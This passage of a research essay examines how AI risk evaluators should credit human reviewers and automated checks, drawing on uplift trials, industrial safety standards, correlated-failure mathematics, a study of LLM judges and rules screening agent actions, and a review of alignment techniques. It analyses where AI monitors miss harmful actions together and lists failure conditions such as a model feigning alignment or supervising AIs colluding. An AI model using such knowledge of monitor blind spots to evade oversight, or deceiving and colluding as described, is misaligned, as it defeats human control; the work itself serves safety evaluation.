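For ordinary uses of AI, the cautious assumption is that nobody will catch its errors. In tests of dangerous abilities, it is more cautious to assume that the user will catch them, because a person who wants to cause harm with an AI's help has a strong reason to fix its mistakes. A corrected mistake no longer protects anyone, so scoring the model alone can understate the danger. This is the strongest objection to making it the general rule.

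Suppose a harmful task has five steps and the AI gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others. On its own it completes the whole task 33% of the time. If the user can repair half of its failures at each step, the figure rises to 59%.

Guidelines from METR (2024) for measuring what AI agents can do take a similar approach to some failures. METR asks evaluators to separate "real" limitations, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, from "spurious" ones that are easy to fix, such as a refusal on ethical grounds or an answer submitted without checking. Evaluators can repair a spurious failure and continue the run, or count the run as a success, because a user might remove the same obstacle with better prompts, tools or further training. Forgiving these errors makes the AI look more dangerous, which is the opposite of what happens when evaluators discount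 errors because of oversight. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

Researchers can also measure people and AI together. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes "uplift" as the change in human capability or performance that results from access to AI. An uplift trial compares people with and without that access. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), automated tests are easier to reproduce but poorly model the back-and-forth of real misuse.

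Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several LLMs raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, novices with LLMs scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. An evaluator who tested only the models would have underestimated what a novice could do with them. However, a few participants had found some of these questions posted online, which may account for part of the gap.

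On most of the other tests, the best model alone scored higher than the novices with LLMs. In molecular biology, for example, the scores were 49.2% and 25.3%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the novices may have relied on the models too little. A cautious evaluator would therefore want both scores and use the higher one, since a user can always choose to follow the model's answer.

People who carry out physical tasks with an AI's help may not correct its errors. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to eight weeks of laboratory work with or without LLMs. Only 5.2% of those with LLMs completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. The novices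 with LLMs made their first requests sooner but asked for the right materials about as often as the others. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that LLMs made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* was more positive, stating that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do.

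The results for hacking were also mixed. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 157 people, run for the UK's AI Security Institute. AI access had mostly insignificant effects on whether participants completed a whole attack. On the easiest attack, it raised completion by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with technical skills. Refusals slowed half of the participants with AI, so the trial may understate what people could do with safeguards off, which is how developers often run their own tests. Aguirre and colleagues still recommend that studies of people working with AI become a standard part of assessing cyber capabilities.

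All three trials used models from 2025, which current models far surpass, so they are better evidence about how to test than about today's danger. They also suggest that users differ as much in their ability to repair an AI's mistakes as workplaces do in their ability to catch them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user. Limited expertise and the physical work still hold back people acting alone, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment. States may gain less in relative terms because they can already do so much, but even a modest improvement in their abilities could matter more.

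## The case for crediting only proven checks

An evaluator can also take a middle position and discount an AI error only if someone has shown that a later check catches errors of that kind. Chemical plants, carmakers, medical device manufacturers and nuclear power stations have long had to decide how far to rely on a person or device that acts after something has gone wrong. Most of their written rules allow some credit for such safeguards under certain conditions.

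### Layers of protection

Engineers in the oil and chemical industries use layer of protection analysis to estimate how often a fault will lead to an accident. They start with the frequency of the fault, such as a stuck gauge on a fuel tank, and multiply it by the probability that each layer of protection will fail when the plant needs it. An evaluator who multiplies an AI's raw error rate by the share of errors that reviewers miss does the same calculation. But plant engineers have strict rules about which layers they may count.

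In 2005, an overfilled petrol tank at Buncefield, north of London, led to a huge explosion. After the explosion, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009) set out rules for British fuel depots. A layer of protection has to be effective, independent and auditable.

An effective layer of protection detects the danger, determines what to do and brings the danger under control in time, without help from any other layer. An alarm is therefore only part of a layer, which also needs an operator who notices and understands the alarm and a valve or pump that the operator can shut off.

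An independent layer shares no sensor, person or valve with another layer or with the original fault. In the simplest form of the analysis, an operator whose mistake caused the overfilling gets no credit for responding to the alarm that follows. Analysts may allow some overlap in a more detailed study if they justify it.

Auditing a layer of protection means checking repeatedly that it still works. Engineers can test a sensor on a schedule. For people, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) recommends drills, observed practical tests and some equivalent of the functional tests used on hardware. It also lists "management of change" among the core attributes of a layer, since a change to the plant can weaken a protection that used to work.

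A company can claim that an operator's response to an ordinary alarm reduces the estimated risk by a factor of ten at most. To claim more, it has to treat the alarm and its operator as a safety system and meet a stricter standard, according to *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE's *Control systems* typically assumes 1 failure in 10 for a well-designed system. It allows 1 in 100 at best, where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps monitoring them.

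These figures limit what a company may claim, but a particular control room may do worse. In *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, Logerot asks whether companies do enough to ensure that the response has a 90% chance of success.

### A shared sensor

Suppose a fault occurs once every ten years. The operator fails to respond properly to the alarm 1 time in 10, and an automatic trip, which shuts the valve without human help, fails 1 time in 100. If the two are independent, the expected frequency of accidents is

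$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 \text{ per year},$$

or one accident every 10,000 years.

Now suppose that the alarm and the trip both depend on one sensor, which fails 1 time in 200. The overall failure rates of the alarm response and the trip stay the same, but the sensor now accounts for half of the trip's failures, and each time it fails the alarm stays silent too. The probability that both layers fail is the probability that the sensor fails, plus the probability that it works but both layers fail for other reasons:

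$$0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.0955 \times 0.00503 \approx 0.0055.$$

| Arrangement | Probability that no layer works | One accident every |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm and trip independent | 0.001 | 10,000 years |
| Alarm and trip share a sensor | 0.0055 | about 1,800 years |
| Credit for the trip only | 0.01 | 1,000 years |
| The shared sensor's failure is the original fault | 1 | 10 years |

The third row counts two layers that share a component as one. This rule is somewhat too pessimistic here, but an engineer can apply it without knowing how often the sensor fails. In the last row, the tank overflows because the sensor reads too low, and the alarm and trip rely on the same wrong reading.

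Better operators would barely help when both layers share a sensor. If operators failed to respond only 1 time in 100, two independent layers would allow one accident every 100,000 years, but two layers sharing a sensor would still allow one about every 2,000 years.

Engineers do sometimes credit checks they haven't proven. In *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) looked at 15 analyses that fuel storage companies had submitted to HSE. Many failed to show that their layers of protection were independent, and the same level gauge or controller often appeared in more than one layer. The 1-in-10 figure for operator failure usually came from the relevant standard, with no evidence from the site.

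One company divided its estimated risk by five for staff training and by two again for its fire alarm and emergency procedures, which made the estimate ten times lower. The reviewers thought neither reduction belonged in the analysis. Only one of the 15 analyses tested how much its conclusion depended on its assumptions.

Some of the mistakes did not favour the companies, such as assumed failure rates that looked too high, and 11 of the 15 analyses recommended a new or better protection system. But many of the analyses claimed credit without evidence, even though consultants had carried out most of them and the companies submitted them to a regulator under a published standard. A rule that evaluators may credit only proven checks would probably need someone independent to examine the proof.

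### When one person checks another

Fuel depots also have people check each other's work, which resembles reviewing an AI's output more closely than responding to an alarm does. The Process Safety Leadership Group warns that such checks often reduce risk less than people expect, and advises asking why the checker would notice an error that the first person missed.

A worker has to open a valve before a transfer, and a checker has to confirm that it is open. If the worker forgets, the check may never happen, because finishing the task is what prompts it. If the worker opens the wrong valve and then points it out to the checker, the checker will confirm that it is open. If the worker opens the right valve only partway, the checker may have no more information than the worker did. The worker may also take less care, knowing that somebody will check.

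The group gives no standard figure for how often a checker succeeds. A specialist in human error has to justify a figure for each case, and if there is any doubt, the company should claim no credit for the check. Informal checks get no significant credit even if they sometimes help, because nobody is required to carry them out and they can change without anyone noticing.

Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, adds that companies often claim credit for an operator's check after showing only that the operator would detect the problem, not that they would then take the right action. HSE also does not treat an operator as an independent layer if the operator has other demands on their time. Many people who review AI output have other work to do, so they would not count as an independent layer under that rule.

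### Scoring detection

Manufacturers often use failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a product or process could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for frequency and for detection, where a detection score of 10 means that existing controls are very unlikely to catch it. For decades they multiplied the three scores into a "risk priority number" and dealt with the highest numbers first. Lowering a detection score from 10 to 5 therefore reduced a failure's priority as much as halving its severity score.

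In an example from Quality Digest (2020), one fault has a severity of 10, an occurrence of 8 and a detection score of 3. Another has a severity of 3, an occurrence of 8 and a detection score of 10. The scores multiply to 240 for both faults, but the first can kill a customer and the second is at worst a minor annoyance. As a safeguard, users of the older method had to attend to any fault with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product.

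*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* objects that the scores are only rankings. A 4 is worse than a 2 but need not be twice as bad, so multiplying the scores gives a number with no clear meaning. For example, if inspectors catch no faults at a detection score of 10 and 90% of them at a score of 5, the score falls by half while the number of faults reaching customers falls by 90%.

This objection applies to an evaluator who rates human review as "strong" or "4 out of 5" and converts that rating into a discount. It does not apply to an evaluator who uses a measured catch rate, or to layer of protection analysis, where a failure probability of 0.1 means one failure in ten and engineers can properly multiply it.

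In 2019, the American and German car industry bodies replaced the product of the severity, occurrence and detection scores with tables that assign each combination of scores a priority for action (VDA QMC, *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook*, 2023). AIAG (2019), the American body, says the tables are based on each score individually as well as in combination. SAE International added the method to *J1739* (2021), another widely used standard. Severity counts most in the tables and detection least. An evaluator who followed this example would report severe AI errors separately, so that a good catch rate could not make a potentially fatal error look equivalent to a trivial one.

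### Drivers and medical software

Carmakers credit drivers' ability to avoid harm through a rating called controllability. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard for severity, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and controllability, which is how easily people could avoid that harm. A hazard is "simply controllable" if at least 99% of drivers or other people on the road could avoid the harm, "normally controllable" if at least 90% could, and "difficult to control" otherwise.

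These ratings determine how rigorously the carmaker must develop the system, on a scale from A to D. A life-threatening fault in an everyday driving situation requires level D if it is difficult to control, C if it is normally controllable and B if it is simply controllable. The driver's expected reaction lowers the requirement by a step or two. Only a hazard that people can control in general is exempt from these levels.

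Proving that a hazard deserves one of the better ratings is difficult. According to the standard, if 20 test drivers all avoid the harm, the carmaker can be 95% confident that at least 85% of drivers would. By the same arithmetic, supporting a figure of 90% would take 29 successes in a row, and supporting 99% would take 299. Engineers therefore rely partly on judgement, which can be badly wrong, as it was when Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly to a fault in the 737 MAX.

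IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, starts from the harsher assumption that the software will fail, with a probability of 100%. Manufacturers then have to consider the harm that could follow. If the remaining risk is unacceptable and could involve death or serious injury, the software is in class C, which has the strictest development requirements. Class B covers unacceptable risks of lesser injury, and everything else is in class A.

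Since a 2015 amendment, manufacturers choosing a class may take account of risk controls outside the software, such as hardware, a separate software system or a clinical procedure. Suppose a fault in an infusion pump's software could cause a lethal dose, but a mechanical limiter restricts the flow to a safe rate. The software could then drop from class C to class A. A limit written into the same program would not lower the class, because the manufacturer has already assumed that the program fails. Under a companion standard, ISO 14971, the manufacturer must also verify that the limiter is in place and works.

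An AI evaluator could borrow the medical rule's approach of assuming the error happens and then asking what would keep it from harming the patient. The 100% assumption would help little in comparing models, since it treats a model that errs once in a thousand outputs like one that errs every time. The rule also shares a weakness that Green sees in government policies on human oversight, because it allows a check outside the software to justify demanding less of the software.

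### Time available and time required

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most detailed rules of the five on crediting people. A power company may want its safety analysis to assume that operators will start a pump by hand during an accident. NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016) explains how the company can show that the operators would do this correctly and in time.

The company calculates the time available from how the plant would behave in the accident. It then estimates the time required by breaking the task into steps, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and walking to a control panel. It may count only the alarms and controls that would still work in that accident, and only the minimum number of staff on duty unless it can justify calling in more.

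Operators must have more time available than the task requires, by some margin. One acceptable margin is the longest time they would need to recover from any single plausible mistake. NRC staff look more closely when the margin is limited, and the NRC gives 30 minutes as an example of a limited margin. If operators have 40 minutes for a task that takes 25, their 15-minute margin would get that closer review.

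People who did not make the estimate should then check it. In the final test, the plant's own crews carry out the task in real time on a simulator. Their average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be shorter than the time available. The company can therefore lose its credit because of one slow crew, even if the average is within the estimate. If the company cannot make the manual action work, it should consider automating it.

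The company also has to monitor whether operators keep the ability, because changes in equipment, procedures or training can weaken it. It does not have to repeat the full test periodically.

### Conditions for credit

These rules differ in how much proof they demand, and the car and medical standards leave more to the manufacturer's judgement than the nuclear guidance does. Taken together, they suggest seven conditions that a check should meet before anyone relies on it:

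| Condition | What the checker's organisation has to show |
|---|---|
| A named fault | The check can detect this particular kind of fault |
| A complete response | Someone or something detects the fault, decides what to do and does it |
| Independence | The cause of the fault, or of another check's failure, does not also disable this check |
| Enough time | Even a slow response ends before the harm occurs |
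| Realistic evidence | The real staff succeed with the tools, workload and information they would have |
| Limited credit | The claim goes no further than the evidence and allows for uncertainty |
| Continued testing | The check still works after time has passed or something has changed |

### Applying the conditions to AI

The requirements for time and a complete response carry over to AI oversight with little change. If an AI agent sends a payment two minutes after proposing it and the reviewer needs ten minutes to check it, the reviewer earns no credit. A reviewer who can flag a bad answer but cannot withdraw it fails the requirement for a complete response, as an alarm without a shutoff valve would.

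Evaluators can also get realistic evidence from a planted-error study, which tests reviewers on known errors, much as crews face a simulated accident under the NRC's rules. If reviewers find 18 of 20 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 90%, but the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is above about 72%. Crediting the lower figure would stay within the limit on credit and give the organisation a reason to run a larger test.

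Figures for how well a check works should come from the workplace where it will be used or from one very like it. The Process Safety Leadership Group cautions that manufacturers may test components in idealised conditions and performance on site may be considerably worse. The same caution applies to an AI vendor's study of attentive reviewers with plenty of time.

Independence is harder to achieve, because reviewers often learn what an AI did from the AI's own account. They are then like the checker who inspects whichever valve the worker points out. The description of the Linux patch, for example, didn't mention that the patch dropped a performance hint. A reviewer who compares a summary with the original documents deserves more credit than one who judges whether the summary sounds right. A second AI model with the same blind spots as the first could miss the same errors, just as checks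 that share a sensor can fail together.

The condition that a check should target a named fault fits AI worst. A fuel tank can overflow for several reasons, but the danger is always a high liquid level, which one instrument can measure. A language model can invent a source, drop a condition from a contract, misread a table or answer a different question from the one asked, and a single catch rate averages over all of these errors.

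Suppose reviewers catch 95% of wrong calculations but only 30% of omissions. If 80% of the AI's errors are wrong calculations and the rest are omissions, the reviewers catch 82% of errors overall. If a new version of the model calculates better, so that omissions make up 60% of its errors, the same reviewers catch only 56%. An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by giving credit separately for each kind of error and none for kinds that nobody has tested. However, the AI will always make some errors that nobody thought to plant, and the study doesn't measure how many of them reviewers would catch.

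The 1-in-10 allowance for operators does not apply to people who read AI output either. An alarm alerts the operator that something is wrong, and a written procedure usually sets out the response. A person reading a fluent report gets no such signal, so they have to detect any error as well as respond to it.

The better comparison is with workers who look for leaks on their rounds. The Process Safety Leadership Group gives no credit for occasional, unplanned rounds. It considers detection more likely when operators have time set aside for checks at fixed intervals, and it asks the company to verify that the checks take place. It offers no default success rate that an AI evaluator could use, either for these rounds or for one worker's check on another.

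Some checks on AI systems resemble alarms or trips. A bank's payment software can block any transfer above a set amount, whatever the AI agent requests. A test can stop code that fails to run, and a confidence threshold like the one in READY can send a doubtful case to a clinician. Evaluators can measure how often such devices work, and the case for crediting them is fairly strong, but only for the errors they detect. A transfer limit would get no credit for a small payment to the wrong person, because it would not block it.

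In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) take a similar view of human oversight. They accept that a person can provide effective control in a well-designed system, but think this requires deliberate design and a substantive argument that the particular system achieves it. They add that the person must understand the system well enough to detect its failures.

Crediting only proven checks gives firms a reason to test their reviewers. If evaluators assumed a 90% catch rate for everyone, even a firm with good reviewers would gain nothing by testing them, and one with poor reviewers would have a reason to avoid it. But experienced editors surely catch some of an AI's mistakes even if nobody has measured how many, so an evaluator who gives them no credit will overstate the harm that reaches readers. A small firm may be unable to afford a full study of its reviewers, but it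 can plant a few dozen errors in a month's work at modest cost, and even that would earn it a partial discount.

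## Whether the AI and its checkers miss the same errors

An evaluator can safely multiply an AI's error rate by the fraction of errors that reviewers miss if that fraction comes from the AI's own errors, because it then already includes the effect of any blind spots the reviewers have in common with the AI. The result is a guess if the fraction comes from other errors, such as planted ones, or if the evaluator multiplies again by the fraction that a second check misses.

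### The joint miss rate

Suppose two checks miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of errors. For each error, let $M_1$ be 1 if the first check misses it and 0 if not, and define $M_2$ in the same way for the second. Both checks miss the error when $M_1M_2 = 1$. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(M_1, M_2).$$

The standard deviation of $M_1$ is $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$, and likewise for $M_2$. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives phi ($\varphi$), the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no data. The joint miss rate is therefore

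$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If each check misses 10% of errors, 1% get past both when $\varphi$ is 0, 1.9% when it is 0.1 and 4.6% when it is 0.4. When it is 1, 10% get past both and the second check adds nothing. Correlation matters more for better checks. If each misses only 1% of errors, a $\varphi$ of 0.1 raises the share that gets past both elevenfold, from 0.01% to 0.11%.

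In the laboratory example, $\varphi$ is 0.44 when the researcher and the AI both miss the same 14% of hazards instead of 6%. The figures from the experiment with GPT-5-mini and members of the public give a $\varphi$ of about 0.29.

### Why separate checkers fail together

Two checkers can miss the same errors even if they never communicate and share no training or equipment, because some errors are harder to notice than others. Suppose each checker misses 2% of easy errors and 80% of hard ones, and that their misses on any particular error are independent.

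| Kind of error | Share of errors | One checker misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Hard | 10% | 80% | 64% |
| All | 100% | 9.8% | 6.4% |

Multiplying 9.8% by itself would give about 1%, less than a sixth of the true figure. The result is too low because a miss by the first checker is evidence that the error is hard. After that miss, the probability that the error is hard rises from 10% to 82%, and the probability that the second checker will miss it rises from 9.8% to 66%.

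Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of a reactor with two emergency cooling pumps. If one fails to start, conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too.

Eckhardt and Lee proved the general result in 1985, for separately written versions of a program. If $\theta$ is the probability of failing on a given case, and it varies from case to case, then

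$$P(\text{both fail}) = (\text{average of }\theta)^2 + \text{variance of }\theta.$$

The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes the failures correlated. Adding more checkers of the same kind reduces missed errors only slowly. In the example above, 5.1% of errors would get past three checkers and 1.1% would get past ten. If the checkers failed independently, fewer than one in ten billion would get past ten.

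Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this result to versions developed by different methods, which may find different cases hard. The variance then becomes a covariance between the difficulty of cases under each method, which can be negative. If the second checker in the example were just as good overall but struggled with a different 10% of errors, only 0.35% of errors would get past both checkers, fewer than if their misses were independent.

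Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, say that nobody could currently defend assuming negative correlation in a real application. They do expect somewhat different things to be difficult for different methods, so the failures of two different methods should usually overlap less than those from using the same method twice. But a very different second method can still be a poor choice if it fails too often. Their main practical conclusion is that engineers have to measure how far failures overlap.

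### Programs that share faults

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written to the same missile-defence specification, and found that the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. The agents came from several companies and wrote in three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the initial tests.

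On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, while about 115 such failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous.

They then formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote within each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. This is a useful improvement, but if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once.

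The groups also varied widely around this average. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 never failed, so the rest must have averaged about 416 failures each, more than the average single program. An evaluator who credited every group with a two-thirds reduction would greatly underrate most groups and greatly overrate the rest.

### The beta factor

Engineers often summarise shared failures with the beta factor ($\beta$), the share of one channel's failures that come from a cause that disables the other channels too. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975, and it is perhaps the most common approach across industries. For two similar checks that each miss a share $p$ of errors, the joint miss rate is roughly

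$$P(\text{both miss}) \approx \beta p + [(1-\beta)p]^2.$$

The first term covers common causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. In the fuel tank example, the shared sensor accounted for half of the trip's failures, so its beta factor was 0.5. If two checks each miss 10% of errors, a beta factor of 0.1 raises their joint miss rate from 1% to 1.8%. Adding a third similar check would not reduce the first term, because in this model a common cause disables every check.

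Littlewood cites hardware data with beta factors between 0.07 and 0.4. A checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, gives values between 0.01 and 0.1 for sensors and for devices such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen note criticism that the checklist's scores seem somewhat arbitrary.

Littlewood also questions whether the beta factor stays constant as components improve. Better testing may remove the faults that affect only one channel but leave the shared ones. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of errors, including 4% that both miss for a common reason. If improvements cut each check's miss rate to 5% but leave the shared 4%, the joint miss rate falls only from about 4.4% to 4.0%, and the beta factor doubles from 0.4 to 0.8.

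### The AI's own errors

The difficulty argument also applies to an AI and whoever checks it, since a task that leads the AI into an error may also make the error hard to see. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the AI's own errors by its miss rate on errors planted independently of the AI. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the checker shares some of the AI's blind spots.

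Suppose reviewers miss 10% of planted errors but 25% of the AI's own errors. If 5% of the AI's outputs contain an error, an evaluator who relied on the planted errors would expect 0.5% of outputs to contain an error that reviewers miss. The true figure would be 1.25%.

When a model checks its own answers, the ratio is probably above 1. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge their own and each other's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had produced each answer. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, it found that models were consistently more likely to accept their own errors than each other's.

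*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a mainly theoretical paper, concludes that tests of a checker must use errors from the model it will check. A checker can be excellent at finding random errors and still miss the kinds that model tends to make. A study that plants errors is therefore more convincing if they are errors the same model made earlier. Even these may be too easy to catch, because researchers can only plant errors that someone has already noticed.

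### Rules and AI judges

Companies often put several checks between an AI agent's proposed action and its execution, because an agent with the right access can delete a database in a single step. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether such checks fail independently by running five of them on 1,119 actions, each labeled allow, warn or block.

One check was a layer of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The other four were LLMs acting as judges, three of them from Anthropic's Claude family and one recorded as GPT-5.5. Yang counted misses on the 560 actions that should have been blocked:

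| Pair of checks | Each alone misses | Both miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% (8 actions) | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Claude Opus and Claude Haiku | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% (6 actions) | 5.2% (29 actions) |

The rules and Opus together missed about as many actions as multiplying their miss rates predicts, but the two Claude judges together missed nearly five times as many as predicted. For the two judges, $\varphi$ is about 0.43 and the fitted beta factor is about 0.46, slightly above the range Littlewood cites for hardware.

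Yang expresses the overlap as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", meaning how many independent checks with the same typical miss rate would produce the observed joint miss rate. If $g$ is the geometric mean of the checks' individual miss rates, the number is

$$n = \frac{\ln P(\text{all miss})}{\ln g}.$$

For the two Claude judges, $g$ is 10.5% and $n$ is about 1.3, because $0.105^{1.3}$ is roughly 0.052. The second judge therefore added about a third of an independent check. The rules and Opus together provided about 2.1 layers.

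This number can be misleading when the checks differ in quality. If one check misses 10% of errors and another misses 50%, including everything the first misses, the second adds nothing, but $n$ is still 1.5. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible $n$ beside each result.

Using judges from different companies made little difference. Pairs that included a DeepSeek judge were worth between 1.26 and 1.43 layers, much like pairs of Claude judges. However, in a retrospective comparison, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found some benefit from mixing models.

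### Independent but weak

A check can fail independently of the others and still be too weak to rely on. One group of 189 actions involved cloud services, databases and similar systems that the standard rules did not target. The rules missed 46 of the 87 actions in this group that should have been blocked (53%). Yang points out that a check this weak lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two fail independently.

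A check's individual accuracy is also a poor guide to what it adds to other checks. When Yang added a set of rules for cloud systems, the rule layer's miss rate fell by a fifth, from 13.9% to 11.1%. But any three of the judges combined with the improved rules caught no more actions than they did with the old rules. The judges already caught nearly all the actions that the new rules caught. This resembles Littlewood's concern that improving individual components may not reduce shared failures.

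The good result for rules and judges warrants caution because Yang developed the rule layer and all three collections of actions come from the same project. The developers had tuned the rules on one collection and added rules when cases in another exposed gaps. Every check missed most of the 558 risky commands from a different team's dataset, and the misses of paired rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

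The study also found only seven joint misses in 560, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. The upper end is nearly twice the rate that independence predicts. Yang's formal test did not establish that the rules and judges were close to independent. Yang concludes that the study detected no correlation between them.

It is also unclear why the judges' misses overlapped. Depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses, hard cases accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses. The rest could come from blind spots the models share, or from difficulty that the measure did not capture.

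### Whether an escalation is a catch

The checks could also return the verdict "review", which escalates an action to a human. GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 actions, and the other checks each escalated between 2 and 17. No human reviewed the escalated actions, so Yang scored every result twice, counting escalations first as catches and then as misses.

The choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions:

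| Result | Escalation counts as a catch | Escalation counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Actions GPT-5.5 missed | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation of its misses with those of other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge significantly beat two judges, in one collection | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Extra actions caught by adding GPT-5.5 to the other three judges | 21 | 13 |
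| Equivalent layers in pairs with GPT-5.5 (other pairs: about 1.2 to 1.3) | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Some of these are changes of degree, but they are large enough to affect which check a company would buy. GPT-5.5 missed about a seventh as many actions as Opus if escalations count as catches, and nearly as many if they count as misses. In all five cases, counting escalations as catches made GPT-5.5 look better.

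The main finding holds whether or not escalations count as misses. When they do, Opus and Haiku jointly missed 35 actions instead of 29, and the rules and Opus still jointly missed 7. All four judges together were then equivalent to only 1.65 independent layers.

The right score depends on what the human reviewer would do. GPT-5.5 let 8 of the 560 actions through outright and escalated 47. If a reviewer stopped a share $h$ of the escalated actions, the number that got through would be

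$$8 + 47(1-h).$$

A reviewer who stopped 90% of them would bring the miss rate to about 2.3%, and one who stopped half would bring it to 5.6%. Yang's two scoring rules are the extremes, where the reviewer stops everything or nothing. An evaluator with real reviewers could measure $h$, but without reviewers it is best to report both extremes, as Yang recommends.

If escalations count as catches, a judge that escalated everything would get a perfect score, just as a reviewer who rejected every paper would if every rejection counted as a success. Evaluators should therefore report how often a check escalates safe actions.

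### Whether alignment techniques share failure conditions

Developers also combine several techniques to train a model to behave as intended. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai ask whether these alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. In their example, ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is still 10%. Even slight correlation makes joint failure much more likely than it would be if the failures were independent, since a beta factor of 0.05 would put the chance at about one in 200.

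Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are relatively cheap to use with current models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs, and a variant uses ratings from an AI. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor. In their analysis, five conditions could defeat all three:

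- AI capabilities advance too far or too suddenly for the supervisor to keep up.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
- Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave more widely.
- Judging an output is not much easier than producing it.
- The model generalises from its alignment training in a dangerous way.

The two techniques that can use an AI as the supervisor could also fail if the AI systems colluded.

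Other techniques have different weaknesses. Representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, is vulnerable to only two of the seven conditions, early deception and dangerous generalisation. AI debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, is vulnerable to more of them but may expose early deception. Dung and Mai therefore think combining the two is promising, although dangerous generalisation could defeat both. They argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the others.

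This conceptual argument is presented as exploratory. The paper does not measure how often each condition arises or how often a technique fails when it does, so its table cannot supply a value for $\varphi$ or $\beta$. Two techniques could share five conditions that almost never occur, or just one that occurs all the time. Some entries are also debatable. For example, the table lists iterated amplification, in which a human divides a task among weaker AIs, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both.

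Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, which are closer to downstream oversight. But one of their conditions matters for human reviewers too. If an error is too subtle for the people rating outputs during training to notice, they may reward it and teach the model to repeat it. Reviewers with similar knowledge would then tend to miss the same error after deployment.

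## How often people catch AI errors

In most experiments so far, people have caught between a fifth and a half of the AI errors, though they caught some kinds much more often. The studies are hard to compare because in some, noticing that something was wrong was enough to count as a catch, while in others reviewers had to fix the error or give the right answer themselves.

### Where oversight of a coding agent fails

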